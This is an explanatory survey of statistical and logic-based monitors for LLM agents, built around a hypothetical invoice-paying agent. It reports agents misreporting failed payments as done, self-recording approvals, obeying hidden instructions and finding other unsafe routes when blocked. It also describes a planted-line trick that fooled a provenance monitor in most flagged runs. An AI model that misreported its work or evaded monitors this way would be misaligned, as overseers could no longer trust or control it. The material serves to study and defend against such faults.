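A critic that waited for a daily average above 2.5 would have missed the change.

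Many teams repeat an ordinary significance test each time new data arrive. A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test. Over ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and over twenty it is about 64%. This chance still rises when the tests share data, but more slowly.

An e-process avoids this problem. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a betting game. A gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the scores have changed. The odds are fair if nothing has changed, so the gambler can't expect to make money. If the $1 grows to $20 anyway, something has probably changed. Ville's inequality guarantees that, without a change, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often someone checks.

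For scores between 0 and 1, the gambler's wealth after n scores can be written as

Wₙ = (1 + λ₁(q − g₁)) × … × (1 + λₙ(q − gₙ)),

where q is the normal average, each g is a new score and each λ is the size of a bet on a fall. The gambler must choose each bet before seeing the score. With q = 0.5 and λ = 1, a score of 0.3 multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and a score of 0.7 multiplies it by 0.8. Seventeen scores of 0.3 in a row would turn $1 into about $22.

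If nothing changes for months, the gambler may lose most of the money before a real change occurs, so Zhou and colleagues start a new $1 bet at every step. The CUSUM version tracks the bet worth the most, while the Shiryaev–Roberts version adds all the bets together. The guarantee then covers the average time until a false alarm rather than the chance of ever having one.

The same idea can work within a single run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a system in which a verifier scores the run after each step. E-valuator divides the likelihood of those scores in a failed run by their likelihood in a successful one, and raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate.

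Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, compared three methods on ratings of assistant answers and of summaries. The ratings came from a language-model judge, and each method watched for changes in the gap between the judge's ratings and human ones. In some streams nothing changed. In others, Li replaced the judge with a slightly more lenient model:

| Method | False alarms: answers | False alarms: summaries | Subtle change caught: answers | Subtle change caught: summaries |
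|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 67% | 73% | 83% |
| Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM | 8% | 3% | 8% | 40% |
| E-process | 3% | 3% | 97% | 83% |

The z-test's catches overstate how well it detects change, since some of its alarms came before the change. Page–Hinkley raised few false alarms but missed most of the subtle changes. It also needed extra unchanged streams to set its threshold, while the e-process did not. Each percentage comes from only 60 simulated streams, but the z-test's false-alarm rate is far too high to be due to chance. The data are single answers and summaries rather than agent runs.

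### Has the agent changed, or the judge?

When a language model rates an agent's work, the score may fall because the agent has become worse or because the provider has updated the model.

Li separates these explanations with "anchors", a fixed set of old answers that people have already rated. The current judge regularly rates some of them again. A change in the agent cannot alter these answers, so if the gap between the judge's and the human ratings shifts, the judge must have changed.

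One e-process monitors the new answers and another monitors the anchors. If only the first raises an alarm, Li's method attributes the problem to the system. If the anchor alarm comes first, or within a waiting period after the other alarm, the method attributes the problem to the judge. The waiting period matters because a stricter judge can make new answers look worse before the anchors have provided enough evidence to raise an alarm.

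In the main test, Li told the judge to mark more strictly. With 200 anchors, one anchor check for every five new items and a waiting period of 300 items, the method flagged the judge in 110 of 120 streams of answers and all 120 streams of summaries. In half of those streams, the system had also become worse. The method flags only the judge in such cases because the ratings of new work are no longer reliable.

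The method can fail with too few anchors. In a test with an artificially harsh judge and a shorter waiting period, it used 50 anchors and one check for every 20 items, and wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 streams of answers where only the judge had changed. Even with 200 anchors, it missed 17 of 60 real declines in the system. The old human ratings also become a poor reference if people's idea of a good answer changes.

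For the invoice agent, the anchors would be old runs that people had carefully labelled. Labelling them would take some work, but without these anchors a company might roll back a good agent because its judge had become stricter.

### Asking the model again

A critic can also compare a model with itself. When a model is guessing, its answers often vary from one attempt to the next. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, measures this variation. It samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates

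H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i.

Suppose someone asks the invoice agent ten times which invoice the manager meant. If it chooses March five times, April three times and February twice, H is about 1.03. If it chooses March every time, H is 0. The agent should make these choices before it acts, so that it doesn't pay an invoice ten times.

Disagreement between repeated runs can be a noisy signal of hallucination. In the LumiMAS tests, Solomon and colleagues had agents repeat a question-answering task three more times and compared the original result with the majority. This caught 83% of hallucinations but also flagged 46% of sound runs. Using five repeats took almost twice as long and hardly improved the results.

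The more serious weakness is that a model can make the same mistake every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer that keeps the same meaning across 15 further samples a self-consistent error. In their tests of four models on trivia and science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

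This drop follows almost directly from the definition. An answer that never varies has the lowest possible entropy, so a self-consistent error looks at least as safe as a correct answer. Larger models may not solve the problem. In the Qwen and Llama families, errors that varied became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If newer models follow the same pattern, this kind of check will miss a growing share of their mistakes.

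A probe on the model's own activations did better, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues then had a second model read the question and answer, trained a probe on that model's activations, and combined the two scores, which raised the AUROC to between 0.81 and 0.93. The second model helps because different models tend to make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

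Most of the benefit may come from the second model. In one comparison, the best combination with a large second model used none of the first model's activations. The remedy is also only partial, because it needs labelled answers and access to the second model's internals, and the range fell to 0.79–0.88 when the training questions came from a different dataset.

### When normal behaviour is wrong

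All of these critics use "unusual", "changed" or "inconsistent" as a substitute for "wrong". This causes trouble in two directions.

Statistical monitors can raise alarms about harmless changes. Zhou and colleagues monitored a hospital's AI scribe, which drafts clinical notes, across a known update to its model. Their monitors detected the change, but many of the doctors said the update had improved the notes. Automatically rolling it back would have made things worse.

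A critic can also learn a habitual error as normal. Suppose the invoice agent has skipped approval for small invoices since its first day. Those runs fill the baseline, so a run that does seek approval may look abnormal. TraceAegis is designed so that new data can add relations to its profile but cannot remove them. If a faulty sequence of steps gets into the "normal" records, it stays acceptable until someone rebuilds the profile.

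Errors that grow slowly can also become part of the baseline. In the CUSUM example, suppose instead that average lookups rise by 0.01 a day and the critic updates μ to the average of the last 30 days. Each day's value is about 0.155 above μ, which is less than the slack of 0.25, so S stays at zero. After a year the agent makes more than five lookups per run, and the critic has raised no alarm. With μ fixed at 1.5, the alarm would come on day 39, but the critic would also flag a legitimate change in how the agent works.

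*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) describes this as a general trade-off. A monitor with a fixed baseline flags legitimate learning, while one that keeps updating its baseline misses slow changes. The paper conjectures that no monitor can avoid both problems against every adversary.

The consequences for the invoice agent depend on what the critic measures and on how the agent usually behaves:

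| Fault | Baseline for one run | Stream of runs | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no approval | Catches it if past runs almost always recorded approval | Catches it if skipped approvals become more common | Catches it only if the agent sometimes chooses to seek approval |
| B: account number from an email | Misses it unless a feature records where the number came from | Needs the same feature, and a rise in such cases | Misses it if the agent trusts the email every time |
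| C: 40 lookups | Catches it easily | Catches a gradual rise that a single run would hide | Usually misses it, since each lookup may look reasonable |
| D: reports a failed payment as done | May catch it if "failed" followed by "paid" is rare in past runs | Catches a rise if someone compares reports with bank records | Catches it only if the reports disagree |
| E: wrong invoice | Usually misses it, since the steps are routine | Usually misses it without later corrections to count | Catches it if the agent wavers between invoices |

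Resampling is worth having despite its weaknesses because it can catch Fault E. The run can look normal, but if the manager's request was ambiguous, the agent may choose a different invoice when asked again. If the agent misreads the request the same way every time, none of the three methods is likely to detect the fault.

Comparing groups of runs can also reveal habitual errors. *Hodoscope* (2026) summarises agents' actions, maps them by similarity and highlights those much more common in one group of runs than in another. People then decide whether these actions are a problem. In one case, an agent misused `git log`, a command that lists a software project's past changes. A language-model judge classified this as "a routine investigation step" until the researchers gave it more information about the task. A company could compare its invoice agent with a different model doing the same job.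 A habit of skipping approval would stand out unless both models had it.

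## What can temporal logic establish about an agent's actions?

Temporal logic is a language for writing requirements about the order and timing of events. Given a requirement and a record of events, a program can determine with certainty whether the record satisfies the requirement. For example, a statistical critic would classify an invoice agent as normal if it had skipped approval since its first day, but every run would violate a written requirement for approval. The program can't check whether the record is accurate or whether the requirement is the right one, and most practical problems come from these two limits.

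### From a run to a verdict

Computer scientists call this kind of checking runtime verification. It examines one run at a time, whereas a full proof would cover every run a system could produce. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, such a proof is currently impractical for systems that contain a large language model.

Runtime verification has three parts. A translator turns the raw run into simple events. For example, a call to the payment tool becomes pay(paper supplier). Someone writes the requirement as a formula about those events. A program called a monitor then reads the events in order and gives a verdict after each one.

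The invoice agent needs only a few operators:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ | Always: at every event in the run |
| ◆ | Once in the past: now or at some earlier event |
| ◆[0, 24h] | Once within the last 24 hours |
| ∀p | For every p, such as every payee |
| → | If the left side holds, the right side must hold too |
| ¬ | Not |

"No payment without an earlier approval for that payee" becomes

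□ ∀p. (pay(p) → ◆ approved(p)).

Suppose the manager approves a payment to the paper supplier, and the agent then pays both the paper supplier and a cleaning firm:

| Event | Payees approved so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Read the paper supplier's invoice | None | No violation |
| approved(paper supplier) | Paper supplier | No violation |
| pay(paper supplier) | Paper supplier | No violation |
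| pay(cleaning firm) | Paper supplier | Violation |

The last event is fault A, a payment without approval. A list of approved payees is enough for the monitor, so it doesn't have to reread the run each time.

This formula is still too loose. An approval for the March invoice would also cover the April invoice from the same supplier, at any amount. The developers can fix this by tying the approval to an invoice i and an amount m:

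□ ∀i, m. (pay(i, m) → ◆ approved(i, m)).

One approval still permits two payments of the same invoice, because "once in the past" stays true forever. The "since" operator can require that the agent has not paid the invoice since the invoice was last approved.

Fault B, taking the account number from an email, needs a formula about where the number came from:

□ ∀a. (pay_to(a) → ◆ on_record(a)).

Here on_record(a) means that the supplier database returned account a. A time window helps with the fraud in which someone changes a supplier's bank details on Monday and requests a payment on Friday. The formula

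□ ∀s. (pay(s) → ¬ ◆[0, 7 days] details_changed(s))

blocks payments to any supplier whose details changed in the past week. It works only if the event log covers both conversations.

Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* that a programmer could write all of these checks as ordinary code that remembers earlier steps. They value temporal logic for its exact definitions and because the same monitor can run every formula, so nobody has to write and debug new bookkeeping for each policy.

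### Five requirements on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested the idea on runs that other researchers had already recorded. They passed the runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor, without running any agent. Their five general requirements demanded an earlier approval for any action that

- deletes or cancels something,
- switches off a protection,
- commits money,
- sends information out, or
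- operates a device or changes its settings.

A list of keywords assigned each tool to a category. For example, a tool with "delete" in its name counted as destructive.

One source of runs was STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which a series of innocent-looking calls ends in a harmful one. The monitor flagged the harmful step in 347 of them (71.8%). STAC contains no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure the monitor's false-alarm rate.

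AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden instructions from the test of AgentSpec's rules, has both kinds of run. The model GPT-4o had obeyed the attacker in 1,931 runs, and the monitor flagged 1,354 of these, or 70.1%. It also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3%. The results varied widely between the four suites of tasks:

| Suite | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
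| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

In banking, the monitor caught nearly every attack but also flagged about four in five legitimate runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general requirements suitable for choosing which runs a person should review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, an alarm came before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it came at that call. The first figure may overstate how often the attack was detected early, because some of those alarms may have been about the user's own request. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay a bill and a hidden instruction then makes it pay a thief, an alarm about the bill counts as an early warning of the theft.

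### Approvals that nobody recorded

The false alarms have a simple logical cause. The monitor raises an alarm about a payment a when

pay(a) and ¬ ◆ approved(a).

None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs in AgentDojo contains an approval, so the second condition is always true and the formula reduces to pay(a). It therefore checks only the type of action, not the run's history, and a list of forbidden keywords would give the same verdicts. This explains the banking results, because both the attacks and the agent's ordinary work involve moving money.

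A better translator couldn't have recovered the approvals. Each AgentDojo run has exactly one user message, which states the task, so the user never has a chance to approve a proposed action. STAC's users send more messages, but only 3 of its 483 runs contain clear permission before the harmful step.

Kekatos and colleagues did find approvals in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policies require the agent to get the user's confirmation before it changes anything. In 52.5% of the 1,980 runs they searched, the user gave explicit permission before the change. However, τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so it can't show how many the formulas would catch.

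Time windows are even harder to test, because none of the three attack collections records real times, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs. Under a rule that consent lasts 24 hours, the monitor allowed an export 12 hours after consent, flagged one after 48 hours, and allowed another after the user consented again. This confirms that the formulas work as intended, but doesn't show how often real agents act on expired consent.

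The invoice agent's log should record each approval as an event with its own time, invoice and amount, because no formula can make up for a missing record.

### Where the account number came from

AgentDojo records what the agent's tools returned, so the monitor can check for fault B. It can flag only payments to accounts that have never appeared as a sender or recipient in the account data. An attacker's account number usually appears only in the text of a message, so the monitor would still flag a payment to it.

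On GPT-4o's banking runs, this change cut the number of harmless runs that raised alarms from 11 to 6 out of 25 (44% to 24%). Detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. These figures cover only the payment requirement, so the starting points differ from those in the table. A similar check on email recipients cut the alarm rate on harmless office runs from 15.2% to 10.9%, while detection fell from 42.5% to 39.2%.

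GPT-4o was a favourable case. Across 22 models, the payment check typically cut alarms on harmless banking runs by 8 percentage points. It could not have increased them, because the new formula flags only payments that the old one would also have flagged.

Attackers can also target the check itself. The monitor recognised known accounts by their format, such as the word "recipient" followed by an account number. Kekatos and colleagues took each run that the monitor had flagged and planted one line in that format, naming the attacker's account. This removed the alarm in 94% of the banking runs. The same trick with email addresses removed 99% of the alarms in the office runs. The planted lines deceived only the monitor, not a language model.

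The repaired monitor trusted a value only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had made. This stopped the trick completely, because a planted line doesn't come from a lookup, and the monitor still flagged exactly as many attacks and harmless runs as before. The weak and repaired versions therefore look identical on ordinary runs, and only a test with an attacker can reveal the difference.

The repair doesn't help if the database is wrong. In the Monday-and-Friday fraud, the agent makes a genuine lookup and receives the fraudster's account number. Kekatos and colleagues propose trusting a contact only if it also existed before the current session began, but they couldn't test this because their data had no session records.

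*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes a monitor that treats any value as untrusted if a tool's output introduced it and the user never mentioned it. The monitor blocks an action aimed at an untrusted target unless the target is on a list of legitimate ones. In a replay of AgentDojo runs from 22 models, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3%, with false positives on 0.8% of legitimate work.

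That false-alarm rate is much lower than in the other study, but Xiao and colleagues took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's own record of what each task should change. A company rarely has such a record. It could use its supplier database in the same way, but the monitor would then block every legitimate new supplier until someone added it to the database.

### Enforcing the order of actions

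The replay studies can't show how an agent reacts when a monitor stops it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the check inside a working agent. Developers using its system, Agent-C, write requirements such as "before opening an order's details, the agent must have identified the customer, and the order must belong to that customer".

When the model proposes a tool call, Agent-C adds it to the record of the run. A solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy logical conditions, then checks whether the run could still continue in a way that meets every requirement. If so, the call goes ahead; otherwise, Agent-C discards it and the model tries again. With an open model, Agent-C can rewind the text to the start of the tool's name and generate a different call from there, but with a commercial model it has to send the whole prompt again.

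Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench. These are the results for ordinary customers of an online shop:

| Agent | Followed the policies | Followed them and finished the task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B with Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |

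The Agent-C paper also introduces 17 shop tasks in which the customer tries to get the agent to break a policy, for example by cancelling someone else's order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in 29.4% of these tasks without Agent-C and in none with it.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run has met the requirements so far, any call that Agent-C allows will keep it compliant, and that every run that ends normally meets all the requirements. The 100% score for following the specified policies is therefore expected. Zero harm follows from that score, because the study counts harm only when the agent also breaks a policy. The task completion results are more informative, because the proof doesn't guarantee that the agent will complete any task.

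The proof does not cover runs that end in an error, which happens when the agent stops before taking a required action. It also assumes that the requirements are right, that the developers' database queries return accurate results, and that nothing else changes the data during the run. The last assumption could easily fail at a company where several people and agents update the same supplier records.

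Approval is also a weak point, because Agent-C records the customer's consent through a tool, `action_confirmed`, that the agent itself calls. If the agent misreads "let me think about it" as a yes and calls the tool, the consent requirement is satisfied and the action goes ahead. An invoice agent that could record its own approvals would have the same problem, so approval should come from a system the agent can't write to. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise argues that something independent of the agent should enforce such requirements.

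Blocking unsafe actions doesn't always help an agent finish its work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies, including one on the τ-bench benchmark in which a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

An agent may do better if a monitor tells it which step it missed. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that names the missing step when it blocks a call, for instance "check the distance first" when an agent tries to book a trip too early. On a set of airline tasks, the share that GPT-5.4 mini got right in all five attempts rose from 34% to 61% with the monitor. In tests with open models, agents under other guards often kept repeating the same blocked call.

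### Writing the wrong requirement

Like any rule critic, a monitor checks only the rules someone has written. In the replay study, 136 of the STAC attacks ended in actions, such as editing a spam filter or changing a calendar, that fell outside the five categories, and the monitor had no formula for them.

Translating a plain-English policy into logic is error-prone. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which language models correctly translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of descriptions into a formal planning language. Anand and colleagues have one model write the formulas while another invents test runs and labels them, and both revise their work until they agree. The researchers acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove the formulas correct, and weaker models produced noticeably worse ones.

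Kamath and colleagues report a more hopeful result, in which a small agent performed exactly as well with shop requirements written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as with handwritten ones. But the example they print shows that such a test can miss differences between the two. The handwritten version lets the agent open a customer's details only if the customer's ID matches the one it found when it identified the customer. The model's version, as printed, accepts any ID once the agent has identified someone.

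The model's version also joins six checks with "or" instead of "and". Each check has the form "if the agent uses this tool, it must have opened the customer's details first", which is automatically true if the agent never uses the tool. Few runs use all six tools, so the combined condition hardly ever forbids anything. Kamath and colleagues describe both versions as correct. They tested the model's version only on ordinary customers, who have no reason to ask for someone else's details.

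*AgentLTL* (2026) avoids the translation from English by having people write formulas directly in terms of the agent's tools and their arguments, though these formulas can still express the wrong policy.

### Reading the run wrongly

A correct formula gives wrong answers if the translator mislabels the events. Kekatos and colleagues found such a mistake in their own study. They had listed "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, but "ack" also appears in "Slack", so the translator labelled `invite_user_to_slack` and `remove_user_from_slack` as approvals. Each of these calls suppressed every later alarm in its run. After they fixed the error, detection in the Slack suite rose from 40.3% to 63.9%.

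On STAC, four monitors, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same number of attacks. But all four read the same list of events, so any mislabelled event would have affected them all, and building the monitors more carefully would not have exposed the error.

Kekatos and colleagues labelled 54 tools by hand, and the keyword labels matched theirs on 47. Using the hand labels instead raised detection on AgentDojo from 70.1% to 79.9%, but also raised alarms on harmless runs from 29.3% to 43.9%.

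Free text is harder to label than tool names. For fault D, a false report that a payment went through, the translator can fail in the same way as a keyword rule, which can miss a report that uses the word "settled". Anand and colleagues use a language model to turn requests and tool outputs into events. The formulas can then be applied to ordinary language, but the verdict depends on a model that can misread the text.

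Some harms can't be detected from the order of an agent's actions. R-Judge, a set of 571 labelled agent records, includes many cases of bad advice, false information and leaked private details. The five general requirements flagged only 23.6% of its unsafe records, along with 16.3% of the safe ones. Xiao and colleagues did far better on the same records, with 87.0% recall and 97.0% precision. But they derived their requirements from R-Judge's list of risks, so the result doesn't show how well those requirements would catch other risks. They describe the records they still missed as problems of meaning, which a check on tool calls can't decide.

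Fault E, paying the wrong invoice, can be a problem of this kind. If the manager has approved the wrong invoice, the formula about invoices and amounts misses the fault, as does the approval rule in AgentSpec's language.

### Duties without a deadline

Some requirements can't be confirmed while a run is still going. A single unapproved payment permanently violates "Never pay without approval", but if the agent hasn't made one so far, it might still do so at the next step.

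An unfinished run can't permanently violate the rule "After a payment, the agent must eventually send a receipt", because the agent could still send the receipt later. Xiao and colleagues therefore use four verdicts: satisfied for good, satisfied so far, violated so far, and violated for good. A missing receipt counts as "violated so far" until the run ends, and then as a failure. Anand and colleagues' monitor prevents the agent from finishing while a required action remains, up to a limit on the number of calls.

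Neither method helps with an agent that runs indefinitely, because the final check never happens. Such an agent's duties need deadlines. For example, if the agent must send the receipt within 24 hours, the monitor can raise an alarm as soon as that deadline passes without it.

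## Can logic check what an agent says and how it reasons?

An agent can take every action in the right order and then misreport the result, as in fault D. To check the report, a logical critic also needs formulas for the report's sentences. Usually a language model writes those formulas and a solver tests them against known facts. The language model can make mistakes in writing the formulas, even though the solver's test is exact.

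### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose the payment tool returns "failed" for the March invoice, but the agent reports that it has paid. The language model might write these formulas:

| Ordinary language | Formula |
|---|---|
| The payment of the March invoice failed | failed(March) |
| If an invoice is paid, its payment did not fail | ∀x (paid(x) → ¬failed(x)) |
| The agent's claim: the March invoice is paid | paid(March) |

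The first two are premises and the third is the claim. A set of formulas is satisfiable if they can all be true at once. The premises entail a claim if it is true in every situation where they are all true, and they contradict it if it is false in every such situation. The solver tests for entailment by searching for a situation where the premises are true and the claim is false, and it confirms entailment if none exists.

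| Agent's report | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "The March invoice is unpaid" | Entailed |
| "The March invoice is paid" | Contradictory |
| "The supplier knows about the problem" | Satisfiable, but not entailed |

The designer has to decide how the critic should handle the third report. A strict critic flags anything the premises don't entail, including many true statements. A lenient critic flags only contradictions, so the agent can invent any detail the records don't rule out.

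Without the second premise, the solver would miss fault D, because "paid" and "failed" would be two unrelated labels. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in a formula makes Cube(x) mean "x is a cube"; the name is only a hint to human readers.

The premise can also be wrong. If the first payment fails and the agent's retry succeeds, failed(March) is still true, so the critic rejects a true report. The formulas should have described each payment attempt instead of each invoice. Brunello and colleagues give a similar example with "Every student passed some exam". One reasonable translation treats "passed some exam" as a single property of a student, so it can't express which exam the student passed.

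### Checking a chain of reasoning

The same method can check the reasoning a model writes before its answer, known as a chain of thought. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates each step into logic and uses a solver to check whether the earlier steps entail or contradict it. If they do neither, a language model proposes extra premises from the source documents or from common sense, and the solver checks the step again. A step fails if it contradicts earlier steps, if the system finds no premises that support it, or if the system can't translate it.

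In one VeriCoT example, the question is whether Charlie, born in 2005, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The step "Charlie is at most 18" doesn't follow from his birth year alone, so VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year.

This premise doesn't contradict the false step "Charlie is at most 15", because a ten-year-old satisfies both. Feng and colleagues write that it would, which shows that even people who design these systems can misjudge what a formula rules out. The solver would find the step unsupported, but to find a contradiction it would need another premise that sets a minimum age.

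They tested VeriCoT on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law (the SARA part of LegalBench), using Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| LegalBench-SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Passing VeriCoT's check is good evidence that an answer is correct, especially on the logic puzzles, but failing it is much weaker evidence that an answer is wrong. These figures imply that if VeriCoT flagged every chain that failed, it would flag about 79% of the wrong answers and 74% of the correct ones on BioASQ, and 90% and 83% on the tax questions. The gap is large only on ProofWriter, where it would flag 89% of the wrong answers and 44% of the correct ones. Some flags on correct answers may be justified,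 since a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, but the study doesn't measure how many.

Feng and colleagues gave the model VeriCoT's objections and let it revise its reasoning, which mostly made it better at writing reasoning that passes VeriCoT's check. The share of chains that passed rose by 8 to 15 percentage points, but the share of correct answers changed by less than two points on each dataset and fell on ProofWriter.

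VeriCoT's search for premises is also risky because it may invent a premise that justifies a bad step. If the invoice agent reasons "this supplier is trusted, so I can skip approval", a language model might supply the premise "trusted suppliers don't need approval", and the step would then follow logically. VeriCoT can reduce this risk by asking another language model to judge whether each premise is acceptable. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that both the translation and the premises may be wrong, so a proof can't guarantee that the original reasoning is correct.

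Failing to translate a step into logic isn't evidence that the step is wrong. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a method that leaves out any step it can't translate or prove and doesn't count it against the model. An agent's critic could do the same and report "not checked" separately from "wrong".

### What Amazon's 99% measures

Amazon sells a logic-based critic to companies. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs", but doesn't define accuracy.

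The service first translates a company's written policy into logical rules, which the company's experts can inspect and correct. When a chatbot answers a question about the policy, several language models independently translate the answer into logic. If the translations agree, a solver compares the answer with the rules. It classifies the answer as valid if the rules entail it, invalid if it contradicts them, and satisfiable if it is consistent with them but not entailed. If the facts assumed in the answer already conflict with the policy, the solver classifies the situation as impossible.

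The technical paper includes a good example of what a solver adds. A park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season. The obvious sum is

(0.6 × $37.50 + $10) × 1.1 = $35.75,

so a chatbot says no. But the park also sells credit at 60 cents per dollar. Using credit cuts the discount to 25%, which raises the fee to $38.125. If she pays $15 of that in credit, which costs her $9, her total with tax is

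($9 + $23.125) × 1.1 = $35.34.

She can get in. The solver found this case, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer.

The measure that exceeds 99% in the paper is "soundness". An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, define this as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. With three translations that all had to agree, their main test came out as follows:

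| | Approved | Not approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid statements | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Other statements | 10 | 548 | 558 |
| Total | 179 | 1,510 | 1,689 |

Soundness, the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, was 99.4% (1 − 10/1,689). A service that approved nothing would score 100%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was only 42%. Of the 179 approvals, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18. If every refusal to approve counts as an alarm, recall was 98% and the false-alarm rate was 85%.

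This could still be useful where a wrong approval would have serious consequences and a person can handle the rest. The service also explains its refusals. In the park example, it returns one scenario in which the senior gets in and one in which she doesn't, and a chatbot can use these to improve its answer.

But the solver only partly explains the low number of wrong approvals. With a single translation, the service wrongly approved 27 statements and correctly approved 317. Three language-model judges that all had to agree did about as well without a solver, with 30 wrong approvals and 366 correct ones. Requiring three matching translations cut the service's wrong approvals to 10, but also cut its correct approvals by almost half.

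### A correct proof of the wrong formula

A solver's proof applies only to the formulas the solver receives. If the language model mistranslates the policy into formulas, the proof is still correct, but it is about a different policy.

Suppose the invoice policy requires a director's approval for payments over $1,000:

amount > 1,000 → approved.

A translator that reverses the comparison produces

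amount < 1,000 → approved.

Both formulas are satisfiable, so a check that tests only whether the policy is consistent passes both. But the second allows the agent to pay $5,000 without asking anyone.

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) proves that a score based only on a solver's verdict cannot distinguish a right translation from a wrong one when both produce the same verdict. The score must be equal for both, so its AUROC on such pairs is exactly 0.5. A critic faces the same limit when its input leaves out the evidence.

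The proof doesn't apply to a critic that also reads the original problem and the formula. Singh and colleagues trained a language model to read both and answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the translation was right. They tested it on 950 translations, of which 260 were wrong but had the expected verdict. The model reached an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.863 for a vote among five samples. However, the logical critic now depends on one language model to write the formula and another to check it.

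Another approach is to translate the formula back into English. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose turning that English into a second formula and testing whether the two are equivalent. This test can miss an error in the first translation. If that translation turns "over $1,000" into "under $1,000", an accurate translation back keeps "under", and the second formula matches the first. In a smaller test by Singh and colleagues, a check based on translating back scored 0.578, while their own method scored 0.950.

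Under these scores, a translation counts as correct if it is equivalent to one reference formula, although a sentence may have several good translations. *FOL-Proof* (2026) instead compares a formula with a set of permitted readings. It also distinguishes formulas that don't match from those the solver couldn't decide on.

### Premises that prove everything

Contradictory premises entail every claim, because there is no situation in which the premises are true and the claim is false. For example, a bad translation could leave the invoice policy with two rules: every payment over $1,000 has approval, and no payment over $1,000 has approval. These rules are consistent until a payment exceeds $1,000. Once there is a $5,000 payment, the solver can prove both that the agent paid the invoice and that it didn't. Amazon's service checks for such contradictions before it reports any claim as valid.

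Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, found a subtle case of this while translating a mathematical reference work into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One entry listed the zeros of a function in order of absolute value, but the translation ordered them by their real parts. No list could satisfy all the translated assumptions, so the theorem was trivially provable. Every language-model judge they tried accepted the translation.

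Mei and Douglas's vacuity check replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions are probably contradictory. The check caught this theorem, but they had designed it in response to this case, so the result doesn't show how often it would catch others.

They also use a numerical check, which tries a statement on specific values. In one dataset, a statement about power series claimed that one constant C works in every case. For the function eᶻ, one case requires |z| ≤ C|z|², or C ≥ 1/|z| for any nonzero z. No constant can satisfy this as z approaches zero. The Lean translation was faithful, but the original statement was false. The language-model judges had all accepted the translation because they compared it with the original, which contained the same error.

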